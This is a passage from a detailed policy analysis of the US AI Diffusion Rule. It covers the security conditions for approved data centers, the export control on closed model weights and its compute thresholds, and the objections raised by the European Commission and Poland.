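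BIS could have tied the cap to the market, as it did in January 2026 when it capped sales of Nvidia's H200 to China at 50 percent of sales to American customers. That cap would rise with American demand. IAPS's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* estimated that it would allow about 890,000 chips. An H200 has the same TPP as an H100, so that is nearly 18 times what the Diffusion Rule would have licensed to India over three years.

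## Approved data centers and the security conditions they had to meet

A company that wanted more chips than the country cap or the small-order exception allowed could ask BIS to approve its data centers. Chips in approved data centers would not count against the cap. BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) split the September 2024 validated end user program into universal and national status. Universal status let a first-tier company build in many countries under one approval. National status covered only one country, and second-tier companies could apply for it too. BIS published the conditions for both in Supplement No. 10 to part 748 of the EAR.

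### Universal status

The owner of the chips applied for universal status, and BIS aimed to decide a complete application within 30 days. BIS could not set conditions for the original approval beyond those in Supplement No. 10. An approved company could build anywhere except in Macau and the D:5 countries, provided it notified BIS 180 days before sending chips to a new site. Under a separate paragraph, the company was to give BIS 60 days' notice of a data center in a new country, and BIS could impose extra conditions or a license requirement there.

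The nationality test for universal status was looser than the one for License Exception AIA, which required both the buyer's headquarters and its ultimate parent's to be in the first tier. Universal status required only one of the two. Read literally, the rule would have let an Emirati group apply through an Irish subsidiary. The ownership checks in Supplement No. 10 would not have prevented this, because they covered only influence from Macau and the D:5 countries. BIS probably did not intend to allow this.

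Companies with universal status had to keep most of their computing power in the first tier. BIS set three limits, each a share of the total TPP of the advanced AI chips that the company owned, together with its parents and subsidiaries:

- no more than 25 percent outside the first tier;
- no more than 7 percent in any one second-tier country;
- for companies headquartered in the United States, no more than 50 percent outside the United States.

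Take an American cloud company whose chips equal one million H100s, or about 15.8 billion TPP.

| Location of the chips | Share of the total | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| United States | at least 50% | at least 500,000 |
| All other countries together | at most 50% | at most 500,000 |
| All second-tier countries together | at most 25% | at most 250,000 |
| Any one second-tier country | at most 7% | at most 70,000 |

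Chips in second-tier countries also count as chips outside the United States, so if the company puts 250,000 in the second tier, it can put only 250,000 more in the 18 partner countries. It needs at least four second-tier countries to place 250,000 chips there, for example 70,000 in each of three and 40,000 in a fourth. Its 70,000 in one country would be 1.4 times as many as all the unapproved buyers there could license in three years.

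Because the limits were shares of a company's total, a company that had reached its limit in one country could add chips there only by adding many more elsewhere. Suppose our company has 70,000 H100-equivalents in Malaysia and wants 80,000. Its total must rise to about 1.14 million, so it has to install some 133,000 elsewhere. If it is already at the 50 percent limit, more than 71,000 of those must be in the United States.

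Retiring old chips could also push a company's share in one country above 7 percent. If the company scrapped 100,000 H100s in Virginia, its 70,000 in Malaysia would become 7.8 percent of its total. BIS had written that a company could not "transfer or install" more than 7 percent, so the company could probably have left those chips in place, but it could not have added any. BIS measured the share for the 50 percent limit on two reporting dates a year, 1 February and 1 August, and a company could apparently exceed the limit in between.

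The 50 percent limit applied only to American companies with universal status. An American company that built only at home and in partner countries could use AIA, which had no such limit, and could have placed most of its chips in Japan. For large American cloud companies, keeping half their computing power at home was therefore one of the conditions for building in the second tier.

### National status

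For national status, BIS set the limit as a quantity of TPP instead of a share. Each approved company received an allowance in each country, which rose on a fixed schedule. The table also gives the equivalent number of H100s, rounded to the nearest thousand.

| Period | Allowance per company per country (TPP) | H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 2025, first quarter | 633,000,000 | 40,000 |
| 2025, second quarter | 949,500,000 | 60,000 |
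| 2025, third quarter | 1,266,000,000 | 80,000 |
| 2025, fourth quarter | 1,582,500,000 | 100,000 |
| 2026, first quarter | 1,899,000,000 | 120,000 |
| 2026, second quarter | 2,690,250,000 | 170,000 |
| 2026, third quarter | 3,481,500,000 | 220,000 |
| 2026, fourth quarter | 4,272,750,000 | 270,000 |
| 2027, all year | 5,064,000,000 | 320,000 |

These figures are ceilings on the chips a company could have in place at a given time. A company that installed 40,000 H100s in March 2025 could add only 20,000 in April, when the ceiling was 60,000. Chips that failed, moved away or changed owner no longer counted. BIS wrote this into the regulation for the company ceilings, but for the country cap it had promised it only in the preamble.

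BIS limited how many chips each approved company could hold in a country, but not how many companies it could approve there. Five approved companies could have held a combined 1.6 million H100s in Saudi Arabia in 2027, while all the unapproved buyers there shared a cap of about 50,000.

First-tier companies could also choose national status, which, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security, was open to companies from anywhere except Macau and the D:5 countries. The American company with a million H100-equivalents could place 70,000 in one country under universal status, compared with 40,000 under national status in early 2025. The national allowance for the end of that year was 100,000. To place 320,000 chips in one country under the 7 percent limit, a company would have needed about 4.6 million H100-equivalents in total. Under the same limit, a smaller cloud company with 100,000 could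 have placed only 7,000 in any one second-tier country.

National status was thus the better choice for smaller companies and for anyone planning one very large site, even though it took more work. A company needed a separate approval for each country, BIS set itself no 30-day target, and it could add requirements that depended on the location. It is unclear whether a company with universal status could have escaped the 7 percent limit by adding a national approval, but it probably could not, since the limit covered every advanced AI chip the company owned.

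A second-tier company's approval also depended on its government. One paragraph of the regulation said the United States "may" seek assurances from the host government before granting national status, but Supplement No. 10 made second-tier companies eligible only if their governments had an arrangement with the United States. If either government withdrew from that arrangement, BIS could revoke the approval even if the company had done nothing wrong.

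BIS still wanted a customer list from applicants for national status, but no longer from companies seeking universal status. Applicants for national status also had to show they could verify that their chips had not left the country. BIS suggested using secure servers nearby to measure "ping times", the time a message takes to reach a chip and return. Kuala Lumpur is roughly 2,500 kilometres from Shenzhen, so even at the speed of light a message would take about 17 milliseconds to travel from one to the other and back. A reply within 5 milliseconds would show that the chip was still in the region.

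### Owners, operators and landlords

A data center often involves several companies, which may separately own the building, guard it, own the chips and operate them. The company that owned the chips applied for approval, and if a different company operated them, that company needed its own approval. If the owner sought universal status, the operator needed universal status too, which a Malaysian or Indian company could not get.

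An American company with universal status could therefore rent space in a Malaysian building, but it could not hand the chips to a Malaysian operator. It also had to name the other companies involved and provide signed certifications from them for any condition it could not meet itself. The rule on operators supports the forecast by Patel and colleagues that local data-center owners would lose business, because local companies without their own approval could supply only land, power and buildings.

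### Ties to China and other embargoed countries

The first group of conditions applied to the company, its parents and its subsidiaries. None of them could have ties to military or military-intelligence bodies as the EAR define them, a category BIS uses chiefly for China, Russia and a few other countries. Research agreements and joint activities counted as ties.

The Treasury restricts what US citizens and companies may invest in Chinese firms that work on advanced chips, AI and quantum technology. In Supplement No. 10, BIS required foreign applicants, such as Japanese or Indian companies, to follow those restrictions as if they were American. They also had to notify the US government of every joint venture with a company headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country.

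A company also had to report any stake in it, or loan to it, held by an investor from Macau, a D:5 country or a US blacklist. Companies listed on a first-tier stock exchange could ignore holdings below 1 percent or $1 million, whichever was lower. For any company worth more than $100 million, the limit was therefore $1 million. In a company worth $1 trillion, that is 0.0001 percent of the shares, and large listed companies seldom know who holds stakes that small. BIS would also assess foreign control using the US government's manual for contractors that handle classified information.

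The equipment requirement was probably the most expensive condition for many second-tier applicants. An applicant had to show that it no longer depended on advanced AI chips or advanced networking equipment from companies headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country. It also had to stop depending on equipment, such as Huawei's, that the Federal Communications Commission, the US telecommunications regulator, lists as a security risk.

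BIS left the scope of the equipment restriction unclear. On the application form, companies had to provide only a plan to keep such equipment out of the data center, but Supplement No. 10 placed the duty on the company without limiting it to the data center. A telephone company that ran its mobile network on Huawei equipment could have satisfied the form by buying different switches for its data center, but under Supplement No. 10 it might have had to rebuild its network.

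The Emirati company G42 spent months meeting similar demands, which gives an idea of the effort required. Publishing the conditions would have made the demands predictable, but no easier to meet.

### Security of buildings, staff and model weights

BIS required approved data centers to meet security controls from a National Institute of Standards and Technology catalog, at a level consistent with FedRAMP High. FedRAMP High is the strictest level of the program federal agencies use to approve cloud services, and the US government applies it to its own sensitive computing. BIS also required nine more controls from the same catalog, including test break-ins at the facility and a permanent security operations center.

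An outside assessor had to certify compliance every year. The assessor needed FedRAMP accreditation and had to have already certified a cloud provider at the High level. The server area could have no windows, and the site needed either round-the-clock guard patrols or an intrusion alarm with a response within 15 minutes. The operator also needed procedures to prevent the seizure of its chips, presumably including seizure by the host government.

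Staff were vetted on their work history rather than their nationality. Anyone with unescorted access had to be checked against US sanctions lists. People who had worked for the government, armed forces or intelligence services of a D:5 country, or for a blacklisted organization, were barred from such access. Former employees of ordinary companies headquartered in those countries needed extra vetting. A Malaysian engineer who had spent five years at Alibaba could therefore work in an approved data center, but only after investigators had looked into any continuing ties to the company.

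Operators also had to store the model weights that the rule controlled, those of the most advanced closed models, on devices that held no other organization's data. For each interface that gave direct or indirect access to the weights, they had to determine how fast data could leave and cap the rate at what the interface needed for its legitimate purpose. If someone could extract the weights through an interface in six months or less, the operator had to restrict that interface to a narrow, carefully reviewed set of functions.

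If a model's weights fill one terabyte, a thief would need to copy roughly 63,000 bytes per second to take them all in six months (about 15.8 million seconds). An administrator's connection that allowed faster copying would have come under the stricter rule. The public interface of a popular chatbot would have too, because the text sent to thousands of users at once easily exceeds that rate, even though their conversations are not copies of the weights.

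In the second tier, an approved company could store controlled weights only in facilities that a first-tier company owned or operated. A Saudi company with national status, for example, could have held 320,000 H100s in 2027 but could not have kept a copy of a controlled model in its own data center. Without BIS's permission, no approved company could train a controlled model in the second tier or rent out chips for a second-tier customer to train one. Approved companies could fine-tune an existing controlled model (train it further for a particular purpose) if this took no more than 25 percent of the computation used in the original training.

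Companies had until 15 January 2026 to meet three of the 19 numbered paragraphs: 14 on baseline security, 15 on AI-specific cybersecurity and 18 on staff. These cover almost everything described in this subsection up to the storage rules. Companies also had to meet them by that date to store controlled weights at second-tier sites. An applicant had to certify in advance that it would be ready. But the allowance for national status would already have reached 100,000 H100s by the last quarter of 2025, so a company could have installed a very large cluster before it had to prove that the building was secure.

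### Chip counts, forbidden uses and revocation

On 1 February and 1 August each year, an approved company would have had to give BIS an account of the chips at each facility, including any it had lost, damaged, moved or sold. Another part of the regulation required an overlapping report on inventory and delivery dates by 15 January and 15 July, with a customer list from companies with national status.

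The clause on reporting installed chips was carelessly drafted. It excluded Macau, the D:5 countries and "countries not listed in paragraph (a)", meaning the whole second tier. Read literally, it required companies to report installed chips by site only in the places BIS trusted most. BIS cannot have wanted this, because it needed the missing figures to check the 7 percent limit. BIS could also have obtained them by inspection, since companies had to keep records for five years and admit auditors.

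Approved companies had to track their chips in transit, report thefts within 30 days, and wipe and dispose of old chips in a way that BIS could verify.

BIS also required an applicant to have a record of respecting human rights or a credible plan to do so. The applicant then had to ensure that nobody used its American technology for censorship, arbitrary or unlawful surveillance, or abusive collection of genetic data. A cloud company with thousands of customers cannot see most of what they run, and BIS did not explain how much checking would be enough. This requirement would have been hardest to meet for an operator whose largest customer was its own government.

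A company that broke the conditions risked losing its approval in one country or worldwide and being denied future licenses. That would have been a serious threat to a cloud company with sites in ten countries. But Supplement No. 10 did not require a company that lost its approval to give up the chips it already had, so the loss of future supply would have mattered less to a company that had finished building, until its chips needed replacing.

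### What the conditions would have cost and prevented

The security requirements would have favored the largest American cloud companies. Amazon, Microsoft and Google already sold FedRAMP High services to federal agencies from data centers in the United States, so they had the staff, paperwork and assessors, though they would have had to extend the same controls to sites abroad. A company in India or Brazil with no federal customers would have had to start from nothing and compete for a small pool of experienced assessors.

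The main burden on those companies would have been the limits on where they could build. The arithmetic partly supports Brookings' warning of chip shortages in India and Brazil. Four American companies with a million H100-equivalents each could have placed a combined 280,000 in India, far more than the country cap. But together they could have placed only one million in the whole second tier of well over a hundred countries, and no company could have reached the 7 percent limit in more than three of them. India might have done well, but smaller markets would have had to rely on what was left, or on companies with national status.

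The conditions would probably have worked best at preventing chips from being physically diverted. A smuggler at an approved site would have had to falsify the delivery records, the half-yearly count and, under national status, the location checks, and then get past the auditors. But smugglers had easier routes, such as the small-order exception, which had none of these checks. Approval mattered more for preventing large losses, since approved sites would have held the biggest clusters.

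The ban on storing controlled model weights at sites that second-tier companies both owned and ran was probably the strongest protection against theft of the weights. Where BIS did allow storage, FedRAMP High was a demanding standard for sites in countries with little experience of it. But the US government designed it for sensitive unclassified data, and a determined foreign intelligence service might still have gotten in, particularly with an insider's help. In that case, the cap on how fast data could leave would have been more useful, because it would have slowed the theft and given the operator time to notice.

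The conditions restricted remote access much less. BIS barred approved companies from passing chips to Chinese companies and from renting them out to train controlled models. They could still rent chips to an ordinary Chinese company to train a smaller model or run an existing one. BIS expressly left rentals for running existing models unrestricted unless the United States placed the same restriction on data centers at home. In November 2026 BIS tightened its rules. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that chips now need a license if they are going to a data center that provides Chinese companies with more than 12 million TPP, about 760 H100s.

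### Whether BIS approved anyone

When the original program took effect in October 2024, the law firm Nixon Peabody (2024) noted that BIS had not publicly named any approved data center. After the Diffusion Rule came out, *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPES C76* (2025), a notice dated 29 January 2025, gave exporters two filing codes for shipments under the new statuses, C76 for universal status and C77 for national status.

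It is unclear whether any company applied for or obtained either status. BIS's *Part 748* keeps information about license applications confidential. BIS planned to name approved operators in Supplement No. 7 to that part, but operators could use their approval letters before their names appeared there, so the absence of names would not prove that BIS had approved no one. BIS's later statement that the Diffusion Rule "has never been enforced" does not settle the question either, because companies could apply as soon as BIS published the rule. Most had only four months to apply before the rescission announcement in May 2025, after which companies in countries such as Poland had no reason to seek approval.

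BIS's *Data Center VEU Authorization Guidelines* (Supplement No. 10) stayed in the regulations for a year and a half after the policy ended, and were still there on 26 August 2026. BIS formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule that November in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which listed part 748 among the parts it changed. Morrison Foerster reported that BIS kept the exception for manufacturers and the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product provisions, but the firm did not mention the data center approvals among the provisions kept. Universal and national status therefore probably ended then. The 2024 program may have survived, since BIS had created it in a separate rule.

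## The control on the weights of closed AI models

The Diffusion Rule created the first US export control on model weights. Its new classification, 4E091, covered the weights of the most advanced closed models, meaning models whose developers keep the weights private. BIS also wrote the rule's strictest security conditions for approved data centers to protect these weights. Anyone who obtains a model's weights can run the model on their own computers and retrain it to remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot take the weights back. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, including this control, and formally removed the control in November 2026 with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*.

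Limits on chip exports could not stop a company from training a model in the United States and sending the weights abroad. In the preamble, the Bureau of Industry and Security cited government assessments that AI could make it easier for non-experts to develop chemical or biological weapons. It also expected more capable models to support cyberattacks and mass surveillance.

### Which models the control covered

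The entry in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, covers the "parameters" of any AI model trained with 10^26 or more operations, which are single arithmetic steps such as an addition or a multiplication. Developers had to count the operations in every stage of training, including later fine-tuning, but not those used to collect and prepare data.

An H100 running at 40 percent of its rated speed on 16-bit numbers performs about 4 × 10^14 operations per second. A cluster of 50,000, roughly the cap for a whole second-tier country, would perform 10^26 operations in about 58 days.

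BIS illustrated the counting method with a simple network in which every input connects to every output. If the network has N weights, passing one data point through it takes 2N operations, and working back through it to correct the weights takes another 4N, so training on D data points takes 6ND operations. *Compute-intensive models*, a dataset of large training runs, applies this formula to Llama 3.1 405B, whose weights Meta published in July 2024. The model has 405 billion weights and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), which gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations, a little over a third of the threshold. According to *The Open Weight Paradox*, an essay on open models, 10^26 was about double the training compute of the most advanced models of the time, so the control may not have covered any existing model when BIS published it.

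Developers often train one model on text generated by another, which could have let them leave some operations out of the training count. If more than 10 percent of a model's training operations used unpublished data from a single other model, the developer had to add the operations used to generate that data. If the other model was closed, the developer also had to add the operations used to train it.

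Suppose a company spends 9 × 10^25 operations training a model, a fifth of them on text from its own older closed model, which took 3 × 10^25 operations to train. The total is at least 1.2 × 10^26, so the control applies. If the text had come from an open model, the company would have added only the operations used to generate it and would probably have stayed under the threshold.

### Who could receive the weights

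BIS required a license to send controlled weights to any country, or from one company to another within a foreign country. According to AGORA's copy of the regulation, License Exception AIA let first-tier companies receive weights without a license in the first tier. They could also do so at their sites in the second tier if those sites met the three security requirements with the January 2026 deadline. The sites did not need approved status. The exception did not cover sites in Macau or the D:5 countries.

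BIS presumed denial of license applications for companies headquartered outside the first tier, which was much stricter than its treatment of chips. A Swiss bank could have bought 1,700 H100s a year without a license, but BIS would normally have refused it a license for even one copy of a controlled model's weights. The bank could still have used the model through the developer's website or API, because it would have received the model's answers and not its weights.

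The control could also have affected developers' own staff, because the EAR treats giving a foreign citizen in the United States access to controlled technology as an export to that person's country. Without an exemption, an American laboratory might have needed a license before an Indian engineer could work with its weights. BIS exempted permanent, regular employees of companies headquartered in the first tier, whatever their nationality. A visiting researcher from an Indian university would not have qualified.

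### Weights trained abroad on American chips

BIS also claimed jurisdiction over weights produced entirely outside the United States, using the foreign direct product provisions, as it did for chips made in Taiwan. In effect, it treated a data center as a factory and the weights as its product. If the chips in the data center were subject to the EAR and on the control list, so were any weights above the threshold produced there. Most of the hardware that developers outside China used met this condition. The claim also covered later versions of the weights, such as fine-tuned ones.

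Suppose a French company trains a closed model in France on H100s, using 2 × 10^26 operations. It could send the weights to a German company without a license, and to its own site in Switzerland if the site met the security conditions. To give a copy to a Swiss bank, it would need a US license, and BIS would review the application with a presumption of denial. An Indian company that trained the same model in India could also send the weights to the German company, but it would need a license, with the same presumption of denial, to copy them to its own data center in Singapore.

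The regulation applied even if the French company had bought its chips years earlier, when no license was necessary. BIS needed the control to cover some training abroad, because otherwise an American developer could have avoided it by training in Frankfurt. That is a better reason to control American companies' models than French companies' models. BIS had put France in the first tier partly because it trusted the French government to prevent diversion, and it could have left control of French models to that government.

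BIS would also have found the claim hard to enforce. Weights cross borders as data, so customs officers have no shipment to inspect, and the main threat BIS had against a foreign developer was to cut off its future supply of chips.

Harithas warned that the claim could encourage developers to release their models openly, because the control did not apply to published weights. A French developer needed a license to send a copy of its weights to a Swiss bank, but not to post them online for everyone, including people in China. This difference would be unlikely to persuade a company that earns its income by selling access to a leading model to give that model away. The incentive would have been stronger for a second-tier developer with few customers and a plan to run its model in several countries.

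### The warning to cloud companies

BIS publishes a list of "red flags", signs that a deal may lead to an export violation, and expects a company that notices one to ask questions before going ahead. The Diffusion Rule added red flag 28, which applied to any company that provided computing services to help train a controlled model for a customer with its head office or ultimate parent outside the first tier. BIS reasoned that such a customer could easily send the finished weights abroad, and that the cloud company might then have aided a violation. The cloud company was to ask whether the customer planned to export the model and, if so, had to apply for any necessary license or tell the customer to do so.

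Faegre Drinker's *U.S. Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025) describes the red flag as aimed at cloud companies in the United States that train models for the American subsidiaries of foreign firms. Giving the subsidiary the weights is not an export, because both companies are in the United States. The subsidiary would need a license only when it sent the weights to its parent. The red flag was worded more broadly, but it probably mattered most in this case. Buyers using License Exception AIA and companies with approved data centers had already promised not to rent out chips for such training without permission. An American cloud company with neither the exception nor the approval had made no such promise about its domestic data centers.

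The warning did not prohibit anything. An Indian company's subsidiary could have rented a cluster in Virginia and trained and run a controlled model there without exporting the weights.

### Open models and the moving threshold

The control did not cover published weights, meaning those the public could obtain without restrictions on passing them on. Morrison Foerster attributed the exemption to the smaller scale of open models. Epoch AI's *Tracking Large-Scale AI Models* supports that claim about scale for the period before the rule. Almost half of the large models in its dataset had downloadable weights, but most of those took between 10^23 and 10^24 operations to train. The exemption also fitted earlier advice from NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, which had recommended that the government monitor the risks of open models and the gap between them and closed ones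 before deciding whether to act.

BIS saw little point in restricting a closed model if anyone could download an equally good one, so it allowed the threshold to rise. The control did not apply to a closed model trained with fewer operations than a developer would need, using the most efficient published methods, to match the best open model. To give exporters certainty, BIS added that the number of operations needed should not fall when methods improved. The threshold was therefore 10^26 operations or the highest number previously needed to match the best open model, whichever was greater. The table uses invented figures to show how this would have worked.

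| Best open model | Operations needed to match it | Threshold for closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 4 × 10^25 | 10^26 |
| Model B, stronger | 8 × 10^25 | 10^26 |
| Model C, stronger still | 3 × 10^26 | 3 × 10^26 |
| Model C, after a new method halves the cost | 1.5 × 10^26 | 3 × 10^26 |
| Model D, stronger than C | 2.5 × 10^26 | 3 × 10^26 |
| Model E, stronger than D | 5 × 10^26 | 5 × 10^26 |

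In January 2025 the real figure was well below 10^26. Matching Llama 3.1 405B took at most 3.8 × 10^25 operations, and probably far fewer. The Chinese company DeepSeek had just published DeepSeek-V3, which did about as well as Llama 3.1 405B on common benchmarks. DeepSeek-V3 uses about 37 billion weights for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so BIS's formula gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations.

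Open models improved quickly in 2025 and 2026, partly because better methods reduced the operations needed to reach a given level of ability, so the threshold would have risen more slowly than the models' abilities did. It probably would have stayed at 10^26 operations through 2025 and might not have moved in 2026 either.

The regulation did not match BIS's description of it. According to BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), closed models less powerful than the best open ones were exempt even if they exceeded 10^26 operations. But the regulation compared how many operations models took, not how powerful they were. For example, a closed model from early 2025 that took 2 × 10^26 operations would still need a license after a better open model appeared in 2026, if efficient methods could reproduce the open model with 5 × 10^25.

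Comparing models would have been difficult in any case. BIS referred to "an aggregate of widely used benchmarks" in one place and "an average" in another, and did not name the benchmarks. The number of operations needed to match an open model also had to be estimated, because nobody had carried out that training run. Exporters did not have to make the estimate themselves. They could rely on any published guidance from BIS or technical opinions from the US AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy, or ask BIS to classify a model. Officials would then have had to make the estimate and revise it whenever a strong open model came out.

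A broader objection is that operation counts are a poor measure of ability. JOLT Digest's *Beyond FLOPs* (2026) gives the example of Griffin, a Google DeepMind design that performed about as well as standard models after training on less than a sixth as many tokens. A count does have practical advantages, since a developer can predict it before training starts and officials can check it roughly against the size of the cluster. But the threshold could only rise, so as methods improved, developers could have built increasingly capable models that stayed below it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks from AI, supported the Diffusion Rule in its *Response to RFC on AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), but asked BIS to account for algorithmic progress and to change how the rule defined controlled models in relation to open ones.

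### Further training of open and closed models

A company could download an open model, train it further and keep the result private. BIS left such a model uncontrolled unless the extra training exceeded 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25 percent of the training operations "defined in Note 2", whichever was higher. However, the entry contained two notes numbered 2. One explained how to count operations, which suggests 25 percent of the operations used to train the open model. The other set the moving threshold, which suggests 25 percent of that threshold.

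For Llama 3.1 405B, the limit is 2.5 × 10^25 operations on either reading, as long as the threshold stays at 10^26. Even above that limit, the control would apply only if the model's total training operations reached 10^26, so a company could have added about 6 × 10^25 operations to Llama before needing a license.

BIS used a 25 percent limit for closed models too, letting companies with approved data centers fine-tune a controlled model with up to a quarter of the operations used to train it. For a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, the limit is 5 × 10^25, more than Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B from scratch. BIS presumably meant to allow ordinary commercial customization, which takes far less. MIRI also asked BIS to consider its focus on pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of text, relative to other kinds of AI work.

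### How much the control could have achieved

*The Open Weight Paradox* argues that exemptions made the control "largely symbolic", since Llama, Mistral, DeepSeek and Qwen models all qualified as published. The best open models of 2025 and 2026 were only some months behind the best closed ones, so a foreign government that could not obtain a closed model's weights could usually have obtained a similar open model soon afterwards. A delay of months could still matter if a new model gave real help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and the control would have had more effect if closed models had pulled further ahead.

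The leading American laboratories already kept their best weights secret for commercial reasons and had little wish to send them to companies that BIS would have refused. The control would have affected them mainly when they wanted to run their models in data centers owned and operated by local companies in second-tier countries.

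## How governments reacted

The White House announced the AI Diffusion Rule on 13 January 2025. Foreign governments then had four months to comment or negotiate before exporters had to comply. A second-tier government could ask for a place in the first tier, a higher cap or withdrawal of the whole rule. The European Commission, Poland and Switzerland wanted first-tier treatment. None of them faced a chip shortage yet, so they objected mainly to their ranking and to how it might harm them later.

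### The European Commission's objection

The European Union's commissioners for technology and trade responded on the day of the announcement. In their *Joint Statement by Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen and Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič*, they objected to limits on "selected EU Member States and their companies" and asked that the EU be able to buy advanced AI chips without limits. They argued that the EU worked closely with the United States on security and was an economic opportunity for it, but did not mention the single market, the EU's system of free trade among its members.

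Virkkunen made that argument in private. According to a letter from Dariusz Standerski, Poland's deputy digital affairs minister, to the speaker of the Polish parliament, she told him on 16 January that she had phoned Gina Raimondo, then the US commerce secretary, to express deep concern (Standerski, 2025). She also told him that discrimination between member states was incompatible with the principles of the single market, and that the EU expected all its members to be in the first tier.

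The European Parliament's *US export controls of AI chips* (2025) lists the 17 EU members left out: all 13 countries that have joined since 2004, along with Austria, Greece, Luxembourg and Portugal. The rule thus treated the newer members, most of them former communist states, worse than most of the older ones. The Polish Institute of International Affairs (PISM, 2025) warned that unequal access could cause tensions within the Union.

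Extending first-tier treatment to all EU members would have done little for the ten that already had it, and they might have lost data-center investment that the caps on other members would otherwise have brought them. The Commission could still ask for it for all 27 because the EU conducts trade policy as a bloc.

The European Commission tried to coordinate the member states' response, and governments sent in their national positions on 6 February at its request. Bertuzzi and Pandiello (2025), in *EU prepares comments on US export control rules for AI chips*, reported that the Commission wanted to send Washington a single response and had asked members to tell it about their own talks with the Americans. The rule gave countries a reason to negotiate alone, because BIS could double one country's cap in return for security assurances without changing its neighbors' caps.

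Poland held the rotating presidency of the Council, where the member governments meet, and took the same position. In speaking points adopted on 28 January, it called the unequal treatment a dangerous precedent that broke the EU's unity as a trading bloc. Members of the European Parliament debated the matter on 11 February but did not vote on a resolution.

Agence Europe's *MEPs want to know European Commission’s strategy* reports that Leopoldo Rubinacci, a senior trade official at the European Commission, told a parliamentary committee on 19 February that Washington had "simply not given us an explanation" for its choice of countries. He said talks were on hold while American officials waited for their government to settle its AI policy. When the Commerce Department abandoned the rule in May, a Commission spokesperson welcomed the decision, according to Brussels Report's *Securing AI Chips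 in the Global Race to Build AI Hubs*.

### Free movement of goods and the rule

Within the EU, a company in Munich can send a server to Vienna without filing a customs declaration or having the shipment inspected at the border. The EU treaties also forbid member states from limiting the quantity of goods traded between them.

The Diffusion Rule would have required a US license to move AI chips from Germany to Austria, because Germany was in the first tier, Austria was in the second, and the requirement covered shipments between foreign countries. It would have applied even to H100s that had been in Germany since 2023. Davies (2025), in *What impact will the US' new AI chip export restrictions have*, asked whether someone who ordered chips in Germany and took them to Austria would have to apply for a license in Austria. The application would have gone to BIS in Washington.

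The table shows what the rule would have meant for several ordinary transactions. Each involves 3,000 H100s, more than a buyer could receive in a year under the exception for small orders.

| Transaction | Under the Diffusion Rule |
|---|---|
| A German company moves its own chips from Munich to its data center in Vienna | License, unless the company had universal status; unclear whether Austria's cap applied |
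| A German dealer sells chips to an Austrian company in Vienna | License, counted against Austria's cap |
| An Austrian company buys chips for its data center in Munich | License, because of the company's head office; unclear whether a cap applied |
| An Austrian company rents chips in Munich to run an existing model | No license |
| An Austrian company rents chips in Munich to train a controlled closed model | A German owner using License Exception AIA needed BIS's permission |

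The EU's single market in cloud services would have remained mostly intact, but its market in chips would have split. An Austrian hospital could have rented all the computing power it wanted from Munich, but an Austrian cloud company competing with one there would have had to apply to BIS for its hardware, and its country might have run out of allocation. A foreign investor choosing between Austria and Munich would therefore have had a reason to prefer Munich.

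Customs officers would not have enforced this boundary, so BIS would have had to rely on sellers' records and the threat of cutting off companies that broke the rule. German dealers would have had to refuse some Austrian orders, but a careless dealer could have filled them and delivered the chips by road.

The treaties bind the member states, so a US regulation could not breach them. According to Standerski, Virkkunen's objection was that the rule conflicted with the single market's principles. That is a good reason for the EU to want equal treatment, but not necessarily a reason for BIS to grant it. National authorities, rather than the Commission, license exports of sensitive goods from the EU, and some probably do this better than others. If BIS was worried about diversion, it had some reason to judge member states separately.

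Free movement within the EU also weakens that defense. A smuggler could buy chips in Germany, drive them to whichever member state checked its exports least, and ship them out of Europe from there. BIS's boundary would have made that drive illegal but no more difficult. Treating all 27 countries alike would have been simpler, but BIS would then have had to either trust the weakest enforcer or cap chip exports to France and Germany.

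A Commission spokesperson also warned that the rule might affect current and planned public supercomputers, according to Science|Business' *European AI ecosystem worried about new US export restrictions* (2025). The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking, through which the EU and its members buy supercomputers together, had commissioned nine, including five in second-tier countries: Luxembourg, Czechia, Bulgaria, Slovenia and Portugal. Three more were due in Greece, Poland and Hungary. Greece and Luxembourg were also due to host two of the EU's first "AI factories", centers that give researchers and companies access to computing power for AI.

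The joint undertaking has its headquarters in Luxembourg. If BIS had treated it as the buyer, the headquarters test could also have covered its machines in first-tier countries such as Finland.

Holger Hoos, a German computer scientist who co-founded a European network of AI laboratories, told Science|Business that centers that already had their chips would need new ones, because an AI factory goes out of date within about three years. He saw no reason to exempt Germany but not Luxembourg.

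DIGITALEUROPE (2025), a trade association for technology companies, later asked BIS to put every EU member state in the first tier, which the Commission had also sought.

### Poland

Poland protested more than once a week for the first month. Krzysztof Gawkowski, the deputy prime minister and digital affairs minister, called Poland's placement under the framework an "unjustified and unwarrantable move," according to the Polish Press Agency's *Poland seeks clarity on US AI chip export restrictions* (2025). He complained that the Americans did not understand that Poland was a loyal ally and had not told it beforehand. He also wanted Washington to treat all EU countries alike.

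The cap itself was not an immediate problem for Poland. According to the news site Notes from Poland (2025), Standerski told Polish radio that the country was using less than 10 percent of its limit, which would be fewer than 5,000 H100s. He expected the cap to have no effect on Polish AI in 2025 or 2026 but to become a problem in the long term. In November 2024 the government had announced plans to invest 1 billion zloty (€235 million) in AI, including a Polish language model. At Harithas's price of about $25,000 per chip, the whole sum would have bought fewer than 10,000 H100s, about a fifth of the cap.

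Standerski's letter describes three meetings at which US officials explained little about why Poland was left out of the first tier. On 14 January, US embassy staff could not tell Polish officials which factors had led to the decision. The next day, the ambassador promised a Polish deputy foreign minister technical and political consultations. On 16 January, officials from three ministries met Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for emerging technology. The Americans suggested that they might review Poland's position but gave no details.

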